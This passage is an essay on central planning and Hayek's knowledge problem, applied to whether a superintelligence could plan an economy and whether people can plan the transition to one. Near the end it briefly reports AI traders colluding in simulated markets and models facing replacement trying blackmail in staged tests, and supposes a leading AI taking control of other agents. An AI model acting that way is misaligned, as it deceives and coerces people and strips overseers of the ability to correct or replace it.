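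The averages hide large differences between types of project. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. On average, solar farms cost 1 per cent more than planned, roads 15 per cent, computer systems 73 per cent, nuclear power stations 120 per cent and the Olympic Games 157 per cent. They attribute these differences to modularity. People can build a solar farm, for example, by repeating one standard unit thousands of times and learning as they go. The four types they class as modular went over budget by 12 per cent on average, and the rest by 54 per cent.

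The gap is wider among the worst overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fit these with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects that cost more than *x* times their estimate is proportional to *x* to the power −α. They put α at 2.63 for modular projects, so doubling *x* divides that share by about six. For the others α is 0.97, so doubling *x* only halves the share, approximately. A Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less has no finite average, so the average of past overruns is little use for predicting the next one. These figures need some caution, because the four types counted as modular are also among the types with the smallest overruns, and the researchers had seen the ranking when they decided which types to count as modular.

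If the pattern holds, it is bad news for a designed endgame, since the transition to superintelligence will happen at most once. But the database has limits that matter here:

- Outsiders cannot check it, because the full data are not public.
- Figures for benefits are scarce. When *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) tested whether unexpected benefits make up for overruns, only 327 projects had data on both. On average they cost 53 per cent more than planned and delivered 11 per cent less. For transport projects, "benefits" usually means traffic in the first year.
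- The figures compare results with forecasts. A bridge can cost twice its estimate and still be well worth having.
- The sample favours organisations that keep good records and share them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that these are better managed than most, so the true picture may be worse.
- Nearly half of the 11,011 projects are computer systems, and none of the 23 types is a treaty or a new political order.

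*Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) avoided selection bias by including all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency finished between 2001 and 2016, using public data. The median overrun was 2.4 per cent. Of the schemes with figures for benefits, 93 per cent were worth at least what they cost, although those figures rest partly on the agency's own forecasts of future use. Schemes from the second half of the period typically came in 6 per cent under budget. Roads are an easy case, because the agency and its predecessors had been building them for about a century. Still, the results show that a public body can get better at planning by repeating the same kind of project many times.

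Flyvbjerg's 0.5 per cent is a good reason to expect any detailed plan to miss some of its dates and figures, and to ask what its makers would do when that happens. It is not the chance that an AI plan would succeed.

### What the successes had in common

Four features separate the successful projects from Scott's failures fairly well:

1. **A narrow goal that people can measure.** Anyone could tell whether smallpox cases had reached zero or whether an astronaut had come home. Nyerere wanted a better rural society, and his officials counted villages instead.
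2. **Fast feedback.** Containment teams could see within weeks whether an outbreak was dying out. The German foresters needed about eighty years to see the result of one crop.
3. **People who are free to report failure.** Houbolt could tell NASA's leaders that they were about to choose the wrong route. Tanzanian officials built careers on good news. Flyvbjerg and Gardner credit the on-time opening of Heathrow's Terminal 5 largely to teamwork, which included contracts that did not reward blaming others and workers who felt able to speak up.
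4. **The ability to revise.** Los Alamos dropped a bomb design, WHO dropped its vaccination target, and the Montreal governments rewrote their timetable.

This list comes from a few well-known successes, so it has the same weakness the reviewers found in Scott. Lacking one of these features puts a plan in more danger, but even having them all may not be enough if the problem is too hard. The malaria campaign fell short despite having a measurable goal, and the polio programme kept missing its deadlines despite borrowing a good deal from the smallpox programme.

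Some parts of an AI transition plan could have the first feature. Inspectors can count chips, and a treaty can forbid training runs above a certain size. But people disagree about what "a good world after superintelligence" would look like, and nobody could say when they had reached it. Alignment falls between the two. Researchers can measure how a model behaves in tests, but they want to know how it will behave when tests no longer constrain it.

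Feedback on AI is fast today, since a company can learn a lot about a new model within weeks, but it would be least dependable when building a superintelligence, the step that matters most. If containment failed in one district, smallpox workers could try something else in the next, but people might get only one try with a superintelligence. Tests on weaker systems could be as poor a guide to it as Tanzania's lavish pilot scheme was to an ordinary village.

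Freedom to report failure is probably the easiest feature to arrange. Governments can protect whistleblowers and require outside audits, and companies can publish their failures. Even a secret project can allow some candour. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held open scientific meetings for the staff, although the army wanted each group to know only about its own work. But the public could not question the purpose of a bomb they did not know about, and an equally secret AI project would have the same fault.

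Whether a plan can be revised depends on how far ahead it reaches. An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews and its rule for changing the limits, and these would work as long as governments could enforce their decisions. They would stop working once a government gave an AI system powers that nobody could take back, so the planners would have to get that decision right the first time.

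## What is the knowledge problem, and is it about computing or discovering?

Scott and his reviewers argue mostly from cases. Hayek's more general objection is that no single mind can have all the knowledge an economy depends on. Economists call this the knowledge problem and understand it in two ways. On the computational reading, the facts a planner needs already exist, and the difficulty is collecting and processing them. On the discovery reading, much of the needed knowledge doesn't exist until people act, trade and compete. A fast enough computer or a clever enough AI might remove the first difficulty but leave most of the second.

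Both readings came out of the socialist calculation debate, in which economists argued from 1920 onwards about whether a country could manage without markets for land, machines and materials.

### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a socialist state that could hand out coupons for food, clothes and tobacco, and let people swap what they got. If they traded five cigarettes for one cigar, officials would learn something about what people wanted. But the state would own every mine, machine and factory, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

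One of Mises's examples is a railway. Officials want to know whether to build it, and along which route. They can list the iron, coal, machinery and labour it would take, and what it would save in moving goods. But they cannot subtract one list from the other without a common unit. A company in a market economy would use money. The officials would have only "vague estimates", and they could not work out afterwards whether they had been right.

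Some socialists proposed hours of labour as the unit of account. Mises answered with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make, including the work of obtaining the raw material. Measured in labour, the goods are equal, even though one uses twice as much of the scarce raw material as the other.

Mises overstated his case when he concluded that socialism is "the abolition of rational economy". The Soviet Union ran for some sixty years with almost no market in machinery, and it built railways. But its planners could look up foreign prices, and Mises had already noted that state enterprises can manage when they can copy private firms around them. He also conceded that a socialist state could in theory continue to run the economy rationally after taking over from the market, so long as nothing changed.

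Gmeiner and Harper point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* that China grew quickly with weak property rights, partly by letting firms sell on the market whatever they made beyond the state's targets. They think this challenges Mises, who believed that entrepreneurs need private property, but leaves Hayek's argument largely intact, because so many of the decisions were local.

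### Lange's trial and error

The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). He thought Mises had asked such a useful question that the future planning board ought to put up a statue of him.

An Italian economist, Enrico Barone, had shown in 1908 that a socialist economy could be written as a set of simultaneous equations whose solution would include a price for everything. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve so many equations. Lange's answer was that nobody had to:

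1. The planning board announces a price for every machine and material. Any prices will do to begin with.
2. The managers of state firms pick the cheapest method at those prices, and produce until the cost of one more unit equals its price.
3. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.
4. Everyone repeats the last two steps until supply matches demand.

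Lange thought that ordinary markets find their prices in much the same way. He assumed that the process would settle down.

Hayek had criticised schemes of this kind a year earlier, in an essay he later reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. The second step requires managers to know their costs. Suppose a factory has a machine that nobody will ever replace. Using it today wears it out, so the cost of today's output includes whatever the machine could have earned later. Those earnings depend on future prices and on what rival methods of making the same product would cost. Hayek concluded that the competitive cost "cannot be known unless there is competition".

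Hayek also asked what the authorities would do when another manager promised a higher return from a plant than its current manager. They could look at past results, but a manager who has never made a loss may never have taken a risk, and a good manager may have made losses because an invention elsewhere made the plant obsolete. In a market, people who lose their own money lose control of resources. Hayek thought that officials lending out public property would have no test as good, and would come to favour whatever looked safe.

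For decades the usual history of the debate was that Mises had called socialism impossible in theory, that Barone's equations proved him wrong, and that Hayek then retreated to arguing that the equations were too hard to solve in practice, a difficulty Lange overcame. Don Lavoie, an American economist, disputed this in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). He argued that Mises and Hayek had been talking all along about how rival firms discover what things cost, and that Lange had answered a different question, about an economy where everyone already knows those costs. Hayek's pages on the machine and the managers support Lavoie. But Lange had some grounds for treating the problem as one of computation, since his opponents had complained about the number of equations.

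### Hayek's tin

Hayek's best-known example, from *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, fits either reading. When a tin mine closes somewhere, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin goes up. People who use tin economise, some switch to other materials, and the prices of those materials rise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compares the price system to "a system of telecommunications".

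Taken alone, this argument is about sending messages. Somebody knows that a mine has closed, and a planner with good enough reporting could know it too. Hayek thought reporting would never be good enough for another kind of knowledge, that of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statisticians cannot easily pass that on to a planner, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters. Still, the half-empty steamer exists whether or not anyone reports it, and shipping companies now use sensors and databases that might have seemed fanciful in 1945.

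### Could a computer work out the plan?

Lange returned to the subject near the end of his life in an essay called *The Computer and the Market*. In it he asks Hayek and Robbins "so what's the trouble?" and says that a computer would solve the equations "in less than a second". He calls the market a computing device from before electronics. The essay appeared in 1967, two years after Lange's death, in a volume for the Cambridge economist Maurice Dobb. Tadeusz Kowalik, who wrote about Lange's work, gives that date. Writers often misquote the essay. For example, the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* dates the remark about the computer to 1969 and quotes Lange as promising a solution "in less than half a second".

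Lange was more cautious in the rest of the essay. He admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and he wanted to keep shops and markets for consumer goods, partly to check the computer's forecasts.

The calculation he had in mind looks like this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi sets it out in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012):

maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x

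Here the planner wants to find y, the list of quantities to produce. The list v gives the value of one unit of each product, and v · y is the value of the whole plan. The list x gives the available resources, such as labour, steel and machine time. The table C shows how much of each resource one unit of each product uses. The condition means that the plan cannot use more of any resource than is available.

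Mathematicians call this linear programming, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was one of its inventors. Solving the problem also gives a "shadow price" for each resource, the extra value that one more unit would make possible. These are the prices that Mises said a socialist state could not have. So the method overcomes his objection, provided somebody can fill in v, C and x.

Shalizi worked out how long the solving would take in an earlier essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). With n products, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee he knew of was a number of steps proportional to

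(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of products, n, the time needed to compute a plan grows as n to the power 3.5. The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, down to particular types of ball bearing. Shalizi supposes, generously for 2012, that a computer could handle 12 million variables in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. A thousand locations make 12 billion variables, a thousand times as many, so the plan takes 1,000 to the power 3.5 times as long to compute. That is about 32 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps, because the computing time depends only logarithmically on the error allowed.

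The thousand-year estimate shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the formula gives an upper limit that holds even for the hardest cases, and methods improve. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. In 2019 the computer scientist Yin Tat Lee and two co-authors proved that the exponent in the formula could be reduced from 3.5 to about 2.37. On Shalizi's other assumptions, that would cut the thousand years to five months, although their method is not yet practical. Shalizi says the difficulties "are about scale, not principle".

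Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, costs nearly as much empty as full. Including such costs takes the problem outside linear programming, into a class for which no general fast method exists. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott has argued that planning is easy enough to compute, but Shalizi replies that Cockshott's 1990 method only adds up the resources needed for a plan that somebody has already chosen.

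The inputs seem to be a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Factory managers lie about what they can produce. *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a researcher who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data. Somebody also has to choose v, which means deciding the relative worth of millions of goods, such as how many towels a nappy is worth. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the rest according to their own preferences.

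These arguments are weak against a plan that sets only a few quantities. Shalizi exempts central banks, for example, which fix certain prices and leave everyone else to respond. A treaty that limits the number of AI chips is more like a central bank than like Soviet planning, so the thousand-year figure doesn't apply to it.

### Two networks that stopped

Governments did try to plan with computers. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a network that would link enterprises across the country to the planners. The CIA was worried enough to set up a task force. The Soviet leadership turned down the full version in 1970, and ministries built their own systems instead. The Cosmos Institute says the authorities refused to pay for the network, whose budget it puts at more than a trillion dollars in today's money. The historian Benjamin Peters attributes the failure more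 to rivalry between ministries, which did not want to share their information or lose control of it. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko later joked that, with the help of computers, a complete plan for the following year would be ready in 30,000 years.

Chile's project, Cybersyn, began in 1971 under the socialist president Salvador Allende. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, designed it. State factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for anything unusual. A factory's managers got a chance to fix a problem before the system alerted anyone above them. Officials used the telex network to keep supplies moving when truck owners went on strike in October 1972. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

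Glushkov's network and Cybersyn are poor evidence for either side, though people on both sides cite them. Soviet officials stopped Glushkov's network before anyone could see whether it worked. Cybersyn lasted only about two years, and it was mainly a way of noticing trouble early, not an attempt to solve Lange's equations.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek gave the fullest version of the discovery reading in a 1968 lecture at Kiel, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He says nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. Economists usually begin with a given quantity of scarce goods, but he thinks people discover through competition which things are scarce, and even which things count as goods. On this view, the data for Barone's equations don't exist until firms have competed for a while, and by then conditions have changed.

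Hayek accepted that, because nobody knows what there was to discover, nobody can measure how much of it competition has found. He thought one could only compare whole societies, and that those that used competition had clearly done better historically. This comparison is crude because such societies also differ in many other ways.

Laboratory markets do not avoid this problem. The economist Vernon Smith ran experiments in which buyers and sellers each knew only their own values or costs, and their trades soon settled near the price that theory predicts. This is good evidence that markets can pool scattered information, but the experimenter had assigned all the values and costs beforehand. In *Discovery processes, science, and 'knowledge–how'* (2015), Smith uses "discovery" to include learning things "that people did not know that they did not know", which are hard to assign in advance.

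Hayek also leaves some room for the computational reading. In the same lecture he says that an economy would produce more if everything that anyone knew or could find out were in one computer. He treats this as a standard that nobody knows how to reach.

Israel Kirzner, an economist who studied under Mises, described discovery as alertness, by which he meant noticing an opportunity that nobody has told you to look for. In one of his stories, which the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother cannot calm her teething child. A salesman comes to the door with a colourful toy for five dollars, and the child loves it. Then she sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container. She has both in her kitchen and could have made the toy for less than a dollar.

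The mother had all the facts about her kitchen, but it had not occurred to her to put them together. This is a problem for a planner who only collects data, but a computer might be able to solve it by searching through combinations of household objects. Kirzner's toy therefore falls somewhere between a problem of computing and a problem of discovering.

The Sony Walkman is a better example of discovery. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 over the objections of colleagues. The company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. But Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and he thought they would buy the Walkman. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of survey data would have led to the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

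The Walkman is probably not a perfect example of a product that came before anyone wanted it. Masaru Ibuka, Sony's co-founder, had already asked for a light player to use on long flights. The Walkman is also famous because it sold. Gmeiner and Harper cite a failure rate of about 40 per cent for new consumer products, and presumably some of the failures also had confident executives behind them. They think markets do better than planners because losses soon force firms to drop their mistakes.

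Lange noticed the same thing about new products. In *The Computer and the Market* he wrote that "the creation of a television industry creates the demand for television sets". But he drew the opposite conclusion, that planners should decide on the large investments because today's prices cannot show what people will want once an industry exists. Hayek would have said that planners don't know what people will want either.

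### A planner with a perfect computer

A small example shows where the two readings differ. A town has 100 hours of labour and 80 kits of electronic parts, and can make two products.

| Product | Hours of labour | Kits | Value of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape recorder | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Radio | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best plan is 20 recorders and 60 radios, with a total value of 180. An hour and a kit each have a shadow price of 1.

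Suppose the foreman wants an easy target and falsely reports that a recorder takes three hours. The computer then recommends 10 recorders and 70 radios, worth 170. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the planner's table contains a false number. But the true number exists, and an inspector with a stopwatch could find it. On the computational reading, the same is true of everything the planner doesn't know.

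The town could also make a pocket tape player that cannot record. Each would take one hour and one kit, so it would cost 2 at the shadow prices. The town should make 80 players and nothing else, for a total value of 400, if people would value each at 5, but it should make none if they would value each at 1. The planner commissions a survey, and people say they would value a player at 1. The computer's plan therefore includes no players, the town goes on producing a total value of 180, and nobody ever sees any evidence that the survey was wrong. On the discovery reading, the planner lacks a number that people cannot yet supply because they have never used such a player.

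The planner has a fairly good reply: make five players and see whether they sell. The discovery reading allows this. Sony was a hierarchy too, and Morita overruled the people below him much as a planner might. But there are countless untried products, most of which would fail, so somebody has to choose which ones to test this way. A single board that trusts its surveys would never have tested this one. If Morita had been wrong, Sony would have lost some money while other companies kept backing their own guesses. A planning board could copy that arrangement by funding rival teams and letting them ignore its advice, but that would bring back much of the competition it was meant to replace. So the discovery reading is more an argument for letting many people try things than an argument against governments as such.

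It also assumes that the trials are worth having. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) objects that nobody can predict the consequences of innovation, so what competition discovers may do harm as well as good. Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs in the 1930s, and prices gave no sign of the harm to the ozone layer, which chemists first warned about in 1974.

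## Would a superintelligent planner escape the knowledge problem?

Even with a perfect computer, a planner can't work out the right plan if the table of costs and values contains a false number or lacks one that nobody has yet. But a superintelligence could do more than calculate. It could watch the workshop through cameras, question the foreman, think of the pocket tape player itself and test it on customers. The Cosmos Institute notes that enthusiasm for planning has returned with hopes like these. Jack Ma, who co-founded the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that planned economies would grow because data might help people "find the invisible hand of the market".

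In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful argument in this direction. They ask who should own things and make decisions once AI can do all the mental work that people do.

### How AI could move decisions to the centre

For example, a café chain might have a headquarters and two local managers, with each café owned by either headquarters or its manager. No contract can cover everything, so headquarters can't pay a manager a set fee for finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The three parties first settle who owns each café, then decide how much effort to put in, and finally divide the chain's earnings.

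They divide it according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party gets the average amount that its arrival adds, across every order in which the three could arrive one at a time. In two of the six orders, a given manager arrives last and adds to the whole chain. In one, the manager joins only headquarters. In the other three, headquarters hasn't arrived yet, so the manager adds only what they would earn alone. A manager's reward for extra effort therefore depends one-third on the whole chain, one-sixth on working with headquarters and one-half on working alone.

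The best owner then depends on λ, how many times more an effort is worth when headquarters runs the cafés together, and α, the share of an effort's value that a manager who owned the café could get without headquarters.

If headquarters owns both cafés, the one-sixth part grows by a factor of λ, but a manager alone has no café and earns nothing. If the managers own them, the one-sixth part stays as it was and each manager gains a fallback worth α times one-half. Central ownership gives the managers more reason to work if

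λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which means λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much incentive to work when it is the owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If a manager could get 20 per cent of the value alone, coordination must make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. Suppose running a café requires knowledge of its neighbourhood that only its manager can have. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side cannot use the other café, so it has nothing to coordinate and λ drops out of the one-sixth part. Central ownership now brings no gain, and the managers still lose their fallback under it, so they should own the cafés.

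AI changes this result if it can turn what the manager knows into data. Hayek's shopkeeper knew about surplus stock, and might have known which customer always wanted peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's analysts in Arkansas can now know such things better from its checkout records. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

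Headquarters also has to be able to think about all the cafés at once. If there are N cafés and it can keep track of K of them, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 10, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to justify centralising decisions. That figure falls to 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of 50, and to 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100. On this account, even an AI that learned nothing new about any neighbourhood could move decisions to the centre just by keeping track of more cafés.

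Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its head office to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of the country's retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. These trends fit the theory, but they began long before modern AI and may have had other causes.

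Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list exceptions. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, a vehicle on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and people may insist on human judges. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy. This worries them because firms that control more of the economy could also gain more control over politics and public debate.

### A large firm is not a planned economy

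The café model is about who should own a business. It assumes everyone knows what the cafés' output is worth, but a real chain learns this from customers who can go elsewhere. The chain also buys its flour and ovens at prices that other firms helped to set. So the model supports a prediction of bigger firms much better than the idea of a single planner for the whole economy.

Davidson (2024) goes further in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, denying that AI makes central planning workable for either states or firms. Davidson relies on the Austrian school economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that a company can plan only while there are outside markets for the things it makes for itself. A carmaker that produces its own steel can check the price of steel elsewhere to judge whether its steelworks is worth keeping. A single firm that owned everything would have no outside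 prices to check.

Davidson illustrates the point with General Motors, which had centralised many decisions by 1924. When sales fell that year, its managers found they had no reliable figures on how many cars customers were buying. Alfred Sloan, the company's president, had dealers send reports and hired an outside firm to supply data on new registrations. This is an odd example for Davidson's purpose, because the figures already existed and General Motors solved the problem by collecting them, much as a planner would on the computational reading.

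Rothbard's argument is also not decisive against a superintelligence, which could calculate shadow prices for steel if it had the right inputs. But it would have to keep those inputs up to date. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat a manager's knowledge as something that headquarters can acquire once, although neighbourhoods change. A manager with no stake in the café has less reason to keep learning about its customers, so the AI would have to learn about them itself.

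### Can AI know what a bank manager knows?

In an essay, the Cosmos Institute doubts that a superintelligent planner could escape the knowledge problem. It gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these clues. The institute accepts that a model trained on recordings might reach the same judgments. Cars now drive themselves, although the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill.

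The essay's main objection is that somebody has to choose what to record. The bank might keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan, but not the handshake. Data therefore contain human judgements about what matters, and the essay concludes that a system trained on them can never fully escape those judgements.

People do choose what goes into a dataset, but the bank manager also began with other people's ideas of what matters, such as the bank's forms and the warnings of older colleagues, and she went beyond them through experience. An AI that could choose its own measurements might do the same. A bank could test this by giving the manager and the AI the same applicants and comparing how many of their loans go bad. Since a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, both would also have to lend to some applicants they would normally reject.

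The essay also argues that the manager pays attention because her reputation is at stake, and that a system cannot judge its own goals: "A reward function can't evaluate its own weights." This argument is stronger as a reason to distrust an AI's decisions than as a reason to doubt that it can assess a customer. A bank could train a model to give great weight to avoiding bad loans and still have given it the wrong goal.

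General claims that AI cannot hold tacit knowledge look weak in late 2026. Models now finish long software jobs that involve many small judgements no manual covers. Davidson's case rests partly on a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their training data, but AI systems have since found mathematical proofs that were not in any training data.

Some local knowledge is out of reach simply because nobody has recorded it. *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of neighbours who keep saying that their street needs a coffee shop. A central AI could learn this only by listening to them, and Drago and Laine think that collecting all such knowledge would take "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person". They expect people to resist, as Scott's villagers did. Greater intelligence would help an AI guess what people were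 hiding, but would not give it permission to monitor them.

A state could do a lot of planning without knowing everything. One reader of the Cosmos essay granted that nobody could plan everything but still saw "a lot of room for 10xing current central planning". The reader expected states with machine vision and sensor networks to try this and cause serious damage. Scott would probably have agreed, since the foresters and officials he described did harm with far cruder tools. Better tools might have let them see the damage sooner, but only if they had thought to measure the soil.

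### Can AI discover as well as compute?

Phelan and Wenzel (2023), in *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, conclude that a planned system could not replace the market even with unlimited data, because markets do more than add up scattered information. They think the planner would need "an artificially intelligent entrepreneur" (quoted in Davidson) that could think outside the box. Davidson answers that an AI learns only from the past, so "the AI is the box".

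*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) takes the opposite view. It tries to restate the claim that AI can never show entrepreneurial judgement in a form that evidence could refute, and concludes that the evidence is already refuting it. The title compares the human entrepreneur to the "God of the gaps", whom some believers credit with whatever science has not yet explained. The comparison is fair to critics who respond to each new AI ability by naming something else AI can't do.

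An AI agent could in principle do what Akio Morita did with the Walkman, which is to guess that people will want something, have it made, put it on sale and watch what happens. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small online shop, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the model made some "comically bad choices" and earned no profit. This result is a poor guide to what much stronger models could do, let alone a superintelligence.

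But Hayek's argument would apply even to an AI that was good at business. Morita was very good at it, and he still had to launch the Walkman to find out whether he was right. Davidson repeats an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. You probably can't say until you are standing in an airport beside a free fountain, or have just walked five miles on a hot day. An AI with enough records might predict your choice better than you could, because many people have bought cold drinks on hot days. It would have much less evidence about a product nobody has used.

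How far intelligence can replace trials depends on how answers can be checked. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, point out that in games and formal mathematics a computer can mark each attempt as right or wrong. An AI can therefore produce new knowledge there without waiting for people. A computer can't check in the same way whether people will enjoy a new kind of town after living in it for ten years. A superintelligence could simulate the residents, but somebody would have to compare the simulation with real residents before relying on it. It could run many trials at once and avoid many bad ones by guessing better, but it couldn't shorten a ten-year trial.

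The planner would also need to know what the trials are for. Kiesling argues in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* that computing differs from economic calculation, which involves judging what is worth giving up for what. She quotes the management scholar Stephen Phelan: "Humans tell the AI what to care about." An AI could learn a good deal about what people care about by offering them goods at different prices and seeing what they choose, and Lange wanted to keep shops for much the same purpose.

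A superintelligent planner might well give thousands of AI agents their own budgets to back rival guesses. But unlike companies in a market, these agents would need the planner's permission to try an idea. If Sony's board had rejected the Walkman, another company could still have made it. So an AI could probably make discoveries as well as perform calculations, but this ability more clearly makes it a good participant in an economy than a good planner of one.

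### A planner among other AIs

Superintelligence would also make an economy harder to plan. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) predicts millions of AI agents that buy, sell and plot against one another. More computing power would help the planner, but it would also make the economy more complicated. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, add that a planning AI would face the impossible task of modeling how every other AI behaves, including how each of them models the others.

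The number of relationships grows quickly with the number of agents. If a thousand agents each try to predict all the others, they make 999,000 predictions, not counting guesses about one another's guesses. But a planner doesn't always need to predict individuals. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones, because most people's deaths have little to do with one another. AI agents might be harder to predict in aggregate, because if thousands of them are copies of the same model, they could all make the same mistake on the same day.

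Marginal Revolution also assumes that no AI will be far ahead of the others. If one were, it might predict the others about as easily as a chess champion predicts a beginner. It could also avoid the knowledge problem by taking control of them, since an agent is easier to predict if you give it orders. The officials Scott describes did something similar when they rearranged villages to make them easier to administer. The planner would have less to predict, but it would lose the independent guesses that might have shown it was wrong.

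Some things may remain unpredictable even to a superintelligence. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) presents the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that better AI will do little to narrow the range of possible outcomes in romance, politics or culture. He is probably right about many of them, but markets can't predict these things either. A planner would be at a disadvantage only where it had to commit everyone to one guess and a market would have let people make several.

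### What AI may do to people's own knowledge

Writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu called AI socialism a superficial answer to Hayek, but he also doubted that markets would keep information decentralised once they adopted AI. His concern was that a few large companies, such as Google and Microsoft, build the models, and a large part of humanity might get its information from the same one. More companies compete now, but the concern still applies if most people rely on a handful of models. Acemoglu concluded that people who agree with Hayek about decentralisation may have to accept regulation to preserve it.

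Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar later worked out one way in which AI might reduce what people know. Someone who learns how to invest their own savings usually picks up some general knowledge of finance as well, and a little of it reaches other people. An AI that gives good personal advice saves them the trouble. Each person is better off at first, but they contribute less to what everyone knows. In simplified form, the shared stock of knowledge changes like this:

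1/(next period's stock) = 1/(this period's stock + new learning) + s

Here s is how much the world changes in each period, and that change makes old knowledge less useful. If s is 0.1, new learning of 5 in each period keeps the stock of knowledge at 5. If new learning falls to 0.5, the stock settles at 2. If people stop learning, it falls towards zero, and personal advice is worth little to people who no longer understand the subject. In the model, more accurate advice makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Under some conditions, advice above a certain accuracy makes the collapse unavoidable. Acemoglu and colleagues consider having regulators deliberately make the advice less accurate.

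There are signs of the first step, since programmers ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow now that they can ask an AI. This does not show that they know less as a group, because they may be learning elsewhere. The model's result also changes if AI makes discoveries of its own. These add to the stock of knowledge, so it no longer falls to zero, and a superintelligence that did all the research itself could keep it high. The danger is therefore greatest before superintelligence, when AI is good enough to discourage people from learning but cannot yet replace what they would have found out.

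In a second model, an AI learns from people's opinions while they learn from it. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, compare several local AIs with one global AI. For example, an AI that learns about fishing mostly from a fishing town does well, and so does one that learns about farming from a farming town. If a single AI replaces both and gives each town a fixed weight across all subjects, people end up further from the truth on at least one subject. Frequent retraining makes a single AI even less reliable, because the AI learns from opinions it has already influenced.

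This objection to a superintelligent planner is weaker than it first appears. A real system could trust fishermen more about fish and farmers more about wheat, but the model's fixed weights rule this out. The AI in the model also never looks for evidence, and the people in it get no new evidence after the start. The model does show that putting everyone's beliefs into one place can make them less accurate, even when computing power is unlimited.

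### Planning by AI and planning for AI

Whether a superintelligence could plan an economy is a different question from whether people today can plan the way to superintelligence, but people arguing about AI and Hayek often confuse the two. Someone who thinks a future AI will overcome the knowledge problem may feel less worried about a detailed plan for AI, but the people who write that plan must write it without the future AI's help.

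People planning the AI transition could perhaps write a short plan whose main step is to build a superintelligence and ask it what to do. But they would need to know that it was aligned before following its advice, and finding out how to align it is one of the hardest things the plan has to achieve. Robson and Tosi doubt that a planning AI would be neutral. They cite simulated stock markets in which AI traders colluded, and tests in which models facing replacement usually tried blackmail. The tests were staged and are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Still, an AI planner could know everything about an economy and run it for purposes nobody else shares.

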